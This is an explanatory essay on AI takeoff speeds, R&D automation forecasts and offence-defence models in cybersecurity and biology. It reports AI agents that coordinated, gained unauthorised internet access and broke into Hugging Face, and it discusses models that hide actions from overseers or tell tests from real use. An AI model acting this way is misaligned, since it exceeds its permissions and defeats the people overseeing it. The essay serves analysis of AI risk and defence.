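# Whether Defence and AI-Assisted Oversight Can Keep Pace with Slower Growth in AI Capability

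## What it means for defence to keep pace

In writing on artificial intelligence, "takeoff" is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. Its length matters for safety. Systems that write software and design proteins can also help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a toxin, and people may lose control of systems much more capable than themselves. If takeoff lasts years rather than weeks, people have a chance to repair software, stockpile vaccines and learn to supervise AI before the most dangerous systems arrive. Much of the optimists' case depends on that chance. Sceptics doubt that people would use it, or that using it would be enough.

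### Slow and fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave widely used definitions of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defined slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, moderate takeoff months or years, and fast takeoff minutes to days. Slow takeoff now usually means growth spread over years, with large visible effects along the way, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Fast takeoff now usually means the same growth within days, weeks or a few months.

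Much of the drift goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who in 2018 proposed a criterion that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would pass the test, because it falls inside some four-year stretch in which output also doubled.

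At 3% growth a year, roughly the world economy's usual rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Even in the slow case, it doubles in four, which requires growth of about 19% a year.

The two cases can also lie very close together. A reply under the blog post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a toy economy in which total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and let AI output triple every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output climbs from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that climb began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes up the difference, so this narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total grows by only half in the four years before its first one-year doubling,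 and the takeoff counts as fast by the same criterion. AI output grows smoothly for years in both versions.

Economic measures can therefore miss the changes in AI that people most want to know about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a world in which capability rises rapidly inside laboratories while the economy barely moves, so outsiders see little until a company releases something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is Christiano's chief opponent on this question. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange over the 2018 essay, he says he mainly expects economic growth of about 5% a year until the world abruptly ends. On that view, economic statistics would never give a warning.

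The term "slow takeoff" can also mislead. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that newcomers will predictably take "slow" to mean "a long way off". They may also take it to mean "manageable", which does not follow. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI does, so workers can lose jobs faster than they retrain, and hurried officials can write rules too broad to enforce. If a parliament needs three years to pass a law, an economy growing at 19% a year would be about 69% larger by the time the law took effect.

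### Three defences, and how each can fail alone

"Defence" covers at least three jobs. The first is building technology that protects a society whoever attacks it, such as repaired software, vaccines and networks that detect outbreaks early. The second is countering particular opponents who use AI and adapt, for example by detecting fraud, blocking criminals' accounts and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The third is overseeing the AI systems themselves, which means checking that they do what people asked and stopping them when they do not.

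Success at one of these jobs does little for the others. Fixing every software flaw in an employee's laptop would not stop her from reading her password aloud to a caller who has cloned her manager's voice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, judged that AI had very likely contributed to a recent rise in phishing and deepfakes.

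In biology, protective technology can fail to keep pace even if the other two defences do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus copies and spreads itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to people one at a time. Good policing and obedient AI systems would make an engineered outbreak less likely, but would not shorten the wait for a vaccine once an outbreak had started.

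A perfectly obedient AI system would follow a criminal's instructions as readily as a hospital's. Criminals can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines without the developer's safeguards. Oversight can break down even when no criminal is involved. According to Chan and colleagues, in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had set to work on security tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

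### Vulnerabilities, patches and the time they take

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, a login page might let a stranger run commands on the machine by entering a long enough password. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Someone has to find the flaw and tell the maker, who then has to write, test and release the patch. Every person or firm that runs the software then has to install it. The patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so a phone whose owner postpones the update for a month stays vulnerable for that month.

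An unpatched system may be in more danger after a patch is released than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups have used AI to analyse publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. They also cite an industry finding that attackers now turn known flaws into working attacks faster, leaving less time to patch. An AI system that writes patches in minutes helps people who install them within days, but for everyone else it may only show attackers where the flaw is.

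Defence lag is the time from when a dangerous capability appears to when people have working protection in place. When fraudsters learn to clone voices, for example, the lag lasts until banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, even if a security firm announces a detector sooner.

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to prevent it. If a €20 bolt cutter opens a €90 bicycle lock, the balance favours the thief. Advocates of defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, want to shift this balance towards the defender.

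AI-assisted oversight means using AI systems to monitor or evaluate other AI systems on people's behalf. For example, a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot might have a second program read every conversation and send the owner the three in which the chatbot promised a refund the shop does not give. The owner could not read every conversation herself, so she depends on the second program to flag these errors.

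Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. On a small scale, a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years may no longer be able to cross town without it, even though each use was sensible and no one attacked the driver. Bengio and colleagues define a similar idea, "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. Whether better defence would help is a separate question, because there may be no attacker to keep out and no malfunction to catch.

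### The hopeful argument

The claim that slower growth makes people safer circulates widely, often in a single sentence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records it in roughly the form that without a fast takeoff society has time to observe, debate and respond. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a longer version, on which time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

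1. Slower growth in AI capability gives people time.
2. People use that time to develop defences.
3. The defences get deployed.
4. The deployed defences work against the next systems, as well as against the ones that prompted them.

If all four hold, defence keeps pace. None of them is silly, and none is safe to assume.

More calendar time may not be enough for a defender, because an opponent can still pull ahead gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the gap between AI capability and the capability to control it as $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$. $G$ grows whenever the first term rises faster than the second, even if both curves are smooth. But the formula assumes one fixed scale for both quantities, and the paper notes that a growing gap need not be a large one, because safeguards that start with a wide margin can stay adequate while the demands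 on them increase. A more practical worry is that slow growth may not stay slow. Chan and colleagues think that AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, which would leave defenders much less time than they had planned for.

Yudkowsky cites Covid as a reason to doubt that people would use the extra time. Writing with Christiano in 2021, well into the pandemic, he complained that regulators kept to their leisurely pace and that nobody scrambled to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had mostly got their doses. The example is a good one, but the existence of those doses is also some evidence that people do respond. Funding is another reason for doubt. Resilience benefits everyone a little, so each firm has reason to let others pay for it. Bengio and colleagues list British government grants for protecting societal systems worth up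 to £4 million in total and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. They also list a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include AI resilience, which would narrow that gap considerably if a large part of it went there. Even a willing government faces what they call the evidence dilemma. If it acts early, it may entrench measures that do not work, and if it waits for proof, it may act too late.

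The sceptic's case is strongest on deployment. Yudkowsky asks what good it does to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when design is no longer the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues observe that in software, the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors, while attackers need no such assurance. Some defences have been deployed successfully. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, mentions that banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds and that email providers catch phishing messages that older filters miss. But a bank or an email provider runs one central system and can protect millions of customers without any action on their part. A small water utility has to choose a tool, trust it and keep it running, and Nouri says that small utilities, schools and local governments need outside support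 to do so.

Defences that work on today's AI may fail on the next generation, because an overseer faces an opponent whose abilities change and which perhaps has reasons to hide. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, a system that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would not act against its operators' wishes, because it would expect to be caught, but one that could conceal everything might. A long record without incidents from the weaker system would therefore be little evidence about the stronger one. The argument assumes that the system wants something its operators would forbid and that the operators' tools do not improve. Some elements of the scenario already exist. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use. Chan and colleagues call reliable AI oversight of AI an unsolved challenge and add that recent generations have become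 harder to oversee.

The premises can hold for one defence and fail for another. Chan and colleagues suggest that in largely digital fields such as cyber security, threats and remedies might both develop at the speed of AI, so that defence keeps up. They doubt this for vaccines. The premises also affect one another. A frightening but survivable failure of deployed defences could release funding that was missing earlier, and a slow takeoff at least leaves time for such a failure to happen and for people to learn from it. That seems the best reason to prefer a slow takeoff, but it depends on the early failures being survivable.

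### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. They can prove that a gap can widen even when growth is smooth, or identify the quantity an outcome depends on. The value of that quantity has to come from outside the model, and measurements in this field are often scarce.

Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. If the groups are large enough and people were assigned at random, the difference is the effect of the AI. The results are harder to apply outside the study. Nobody can lawfully run such a study on actual weapons, so researchers substitute harmless laboratory work, and Bengio and colleagues note that earlier studies had small samples and became outdated quickly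 as models improved. They also mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a 2025 hacking contest for school pupils and then solved nothing in a professional one. Newer systems have surpassed that result, but it is still difficult to predict performance on one task from performance on another.

Field records, such as incident reports and attack counts, have the opposite strengths. They cover real criminals, real software and real delays in patching. But reported attacks may rise because AI has helped attackers or because defenders have got better at detecting them, and the records rarely separate the two effects. They also omit attacks that nobody detected.

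That leaves expert forecasts, which can address systems that do not exist yet but depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a reply under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter who appears to be Christiano wrote that he had once given fast takeoff a 30% chance by the four-year criterion and had since moved to 40–50%. Most of that probability lay in worlds close to the boundary, and he expected some plausible measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how one values research done by AI. Forecasters who measure output differently could therefore report different odds even if they agreed on every event of the coming decade.

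## Takeoff models and the measured speed of progress

How long takeoff lasts depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Researchers have tried to estimate this speedup since at least 2023, at first with models that relied heavily on guesses and more recently with data from inside AI companies. Their estimates of takeoff's length still range from a few months to many years.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

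Tom Davidson built one of the first formal models of takeoff while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute, which is the computing power ("compute") used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half as many operations doubles effective compute, just as using twice as many chips would.

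The model starts with guesses about how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, how much less would be enough for 20% of them, and how fast spending grows and chips and algorithms improve. It then simulates progress over time. Better AI automates more tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI automates even more. The main output is the time between the AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the one that can do all of them.

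Suppose the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, getting from the 20% system to the 100% system takes four years. If automation along the way raises growth to twentyfold a year, it takes about three. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson also predicted about three years (counting jobs by their economic value), with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The blog compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, because a continuous descent can still be terrifying.

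The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure in advance. At tenfold annual growth, a 100-fold gap would take two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap would take eight. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own values, which is probably the most honest way to use the model.

### When AI does the research

At Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson later studied the narrower question of how far software could improve without new chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated this feedback loop for Forethought. Their inputs include how much software progress speeds up when automated researchers start work, and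 how much further progress each extra bit of research produces. The output is the subsequent path of software progress, which either accelerates or slows down.

Let $I$ be the total research effort ever put into AI software, and $S$ the quality of that software. Suppose each doubling of $I$ yields $r$ doublings of $S$, so that $S \propto I^{r}$. Doubling $S$ then requires multiplying $I$ by $2^{1/r}$. The next doubling requires multiplying $I$ by the same factor, but from a larger total, so it takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.

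If AI does the research, however, the workforce has also doubled, because the same chips now run software that is twice as good. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last but only 0.89 times as long. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long.

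Defenders might struggle even if $r$ falls below that line. Suppose software quality doubles every eight months today, and automated researchers cut that to two months when they start work. The following year would bring about nine doublings at $r = 1.2$, or six years of progress at the old pace, and about four at $r = 0.8$, or nearly three years of progress. The gap widens later because at $r = 1.2$ the doubling times shrink so quickly that all of them add up to only 18 months, after which the formula gives infinite quality, though real software would hit some limit first.

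Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. If research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both triple each year, which gives $r = \ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. They also list other estimates of software progress, some of which cover only part of the training process. If effort still triples each year, $r$ would be about 0.83 with efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, and about 2.1 with efficiency growing tenfold.

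### The compute bottleneck

The derivation assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI systems doing research may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

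How much faster coding speeds up research depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in a July 2026 note how much an eightfold increase in code would raise the output of a researcher who spends half their time coding. If extra code can partly substitute for other work, output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. If it cannot, the other half of each project takes as long as before, so output rises by a factor of only about 1.8, and even infinitely fast coding could not more than double it.

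Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the bottleneck eases as software improves.

This works only if small experiments are informative about large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. They write an extreme version of this as $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$, where once algorithms $A$ outrun training compute $T$, improving them further doesn't raise capability $C$ without more compute. The one study they cite that tried to estimate how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive, so neither side has shown that it is right.

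AI agents may also use up the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this in July 2026, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500. Six AI models, starting from a heavily optimised version, could each spend up to $10,000. They achieved speed-ups more cheaply than humans only on budgets up to about $3,300. Agents like these could give research a real boost without making it keep accelerating.

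### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts its model earlier, when AI is still helping human programmers. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next stage is the automation of "research taste", judgement about which experiments to run, and the model then simulates a feedback loop like the one above. It gives a probability distribution for when each milestone arrives.

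The original version estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The authors trust the uplift method most. In a simplified version of it, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, guesses that uplift is now 2, that this difference doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the difference must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

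The result is sensitive to the starting value. An earlier METR study found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives about 33 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs to each method. The authors concede that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

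The August update also changed the forecast for what happens after the automated coder. Earlier versions applied software improvements immediately, but a better training method has no effect until someone uses it to train a new model. Including that delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. In his personal forecast, Brendan Halstead, another author, gave a 25% chance to unknown delays that would keep this stage from taking less than six months. He also shortened many of the slowest runs because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip research and production.

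### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement of AI progress. METR has people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to its success rate:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for 12 hours or that anyone should rely on it for a 12-hour job.

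In Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizons run from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. How fast that is depends on the period and the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. These figures may look like minor variations on one story, but they lead to very different places:

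| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 12-hour horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 17-fold | about 60,000 hours, or 30 working years |
| 4 months | 8-fold | about 6,100 hours, or 3 working years |
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | about 420 hours, or 10 to 11 working weeks |

The measurements are too imprecise to choose between these rows with much confidence. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

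The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Past progress may look faster than it was partly because AI systems were crossing this range.

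In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few tasks punish mistakes. He also thinks METR's sample of human testers was too small and biased. The 50% success threshold also makes AI look more capable than a stricter one would. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that coding agents could *reliably* complete some tasks of about half an hour. Witkin goes too far when he says the measurements tell us almost nothing about what AI will do to work or safety, because performance on well-defined software tasks matters a good deal to anyone defending software. But the measurements are much less informative about jobs where nobody can write a marking scheme.

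METR has since tried to address this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update based on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

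The same month, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. That is a short period, and he had little data from Anthropic, which has the strongest published evidence of acceleration.

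### The Epoch index and the evidence from Anthropic

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12- to 15-fold, which should add 16 to 18 points. The observed rate is a little lower, but close enough to suggest that this calculation is roughly right.

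Epoch's figures show fast and steady progress, but Anthropic's internal data point to a recent acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining that data and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's previous estimates were lower, at 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model and at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5.

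The estimate rose because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in speed. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

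The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement about the most important number.

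### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to make the next improvement come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three elasticities. (An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.)

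$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{research effort from capability}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{capability from algorithms}} > 1$$

The Forethought condition is the special case in which the last two terms multiply to 1, because AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to software quality. In the general case, with $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{C,A} = 6.5$, the middle term must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

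To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out, in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research.

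But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. METR's November report gives this some support. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a return above 15% per point if the index rose by fewer than five points between the two models. METR rightly treats the polls as very weak evidence, because making engineers faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

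The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it is getting stronger. Two of the people who wrote the economics paper said in a July 2026 note for METR that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR later foresaw no major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Why forecasts differ

Forecasts for the automated coder and for AGI span more than twenty years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update brought the group's forecasts slightly closer. Halstead is more cautious. He got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model and reduced it to 60%. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, whose median date for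 AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

Much of the gap arises because the two forecasts are about different milestones. The AI Futures forecast is for an automated coder that can replace software engineers at one company, while the Institute's is for an AGI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that everyone moves as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Both forecasts could be right if law, medicine and management took two decades longer to automate than programming.

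That would still be a real disagreement about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Forecasters who expect it to carry over will extrapolate from coding and get earlier dates than those who find Naam's workplace data more informative. Forecasters also disagree about whether research will accelerate. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

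Recent evidence somewhat favours the earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Its panel also answered before METR reported on Anthropic. But this evidence does not establish how quickly AI will master work that cannot be checked automatically, and the later dates depend on that.

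### Why defenders meet the jump and not the average

An index can rise smoothly even when every ability it measures changes abruptly. For example, if an index averages 20 skills and a different one goes from useless to excellent each month, the index rises by 5% of its range a month for 20 months. Someone who cares about only one of those skills sees all of its improvement in a single month.

Tasks with many steps also produce jumps, because small gains in reliability at each step compound. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36%, and at 98% in 67%. Going from 90% to 98% is a gain of only eight percentage points on a test of single steps, but it produces more than five times as many successful break-ins from the same number of attempts.

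Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be especially uneven if AI research accelerates. AI improves fastest where it can easily check its own answers, as in mathematics and software, and those skills are also the ones useful for AI research. They call these capabilities "narrow" and those that drive the wider economy "broad". Progress in the narrow capabilities could accelerate and sustain itself while the broad ones improve slowly. Hacking is probably one of the fast-improving capabilities, since it is easy to check whether an attack worked. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks doubling times for cyber tasks separately.

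Some jumps will level off. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles, and further gains depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". A spurt may do little to the long-run trend, but slower growth afterwards does not undo the harm to a bank whose security fails during one.

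Release schedules can make the jumps larger. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a company releases only the last of three such models, outsiders see three steps of progress at once. A security team that planned for 15 index points a year may then not have working protection in time. Early access to the unreleased models would give that team a head start if it could use them to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

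## Models of attack and defence

A new hacking capability usually reaches both attackers and defenders, because an AI system that finds flaws for a criminal can also find them for a security team. Who benefits depends on how much each side gains from extra effort. Researchers have built several simple models of this contest. Many of the inputs are guesses, but more than one model suggests that defenders will have more trouble repairing flaws than finding them.

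### More effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as $E[S] = F(A, D)$, where $A$ is the attacker's investment and $D$ the defender's. They show that treating the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, as older work often did, can be badly wrong. Under a fixed ratio, if $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, then $6 million will overcome $2 million.

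Their simplest case is a ground invasion. Suppose an invading army can attack through ten mountain passes, each with room for 1,000 of its soldiers, and loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defending general does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. If each army has 1,000 soldiers, the invaders all go to one pass, meet 100 defenders, and 800 get through. With 3,000 soldiers on each side, the invaders fill three passes, meet 300 defenders in each, and 1,200 get through. With 5,000 on each side, there are 500 defenders in every pass and nobody gets through. (The mountains are invented, but the ten points of attack and the two-to-one ratio are Garfinkel and Dafoe's.)

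They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Extra resources first help the attacker exploit gaps in the defence, and later let the defender close them.

They find the same pattern in the search for zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a program has $N$ flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

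zero-days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender has missed.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each one with probability $p$. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers are left with $100p(1-p)$ flaws on average. If defenders repair only a fifth of those flaws in time, attackers are left with $100p(1-0.2p)$.

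| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left if defenders repair all their finds | Flaws left if they repair a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 79 |

Defenders gain their late advantage only by repairing the flaws they find. If they repair a share $f$ of those flaws, the attackers' total peaks at $p = 1/(2f)$. When $f$ is below one half, that peak lies beyond $p = 1$, so better search tools always help attackers. At $f = 0.8$, the total peaks at about 31 flaws and falls to 20 when both sides find every flaw.

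The model also explains why some security researchers have thought it hardly worth looking for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find. He is right at $p = 0.01$, because the defenders' search removes only 1% of the flaws that attackers find, but at $p = 0.9$ it removes 90% of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, but they do not claim that every conflict follows it. Two of the conditions are that a defender can cover every point of attack and that full coverage of a point stops an attack there. Missile defenders probably cannot cover every point, because interceptors get in one another's way. If each interceptor works 90% of the time, ten interceptors let through one of ten missiles, and 1,000 let through 100 of 1,000. More spending on both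 sides then always means more hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogens for later work, so their result gives no reason to expect a late advantage for defenders in biology.

### Order, new flaws and opponents who respond

Several assumptions in the zero-day model are doubtful, though they don't all favour the same side. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps defenders. In the extreme case, both sides find the same 50 flaws out of 100. A defender who repairs all 50 leaves attackers with none, instead of the 25 they would have if the two sides found flaws independently. If the defender repairs only a fifth of the 50, attackers still have 40.

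The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add them constantly, and may add more as coding gets faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders gain the late advantage only once they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

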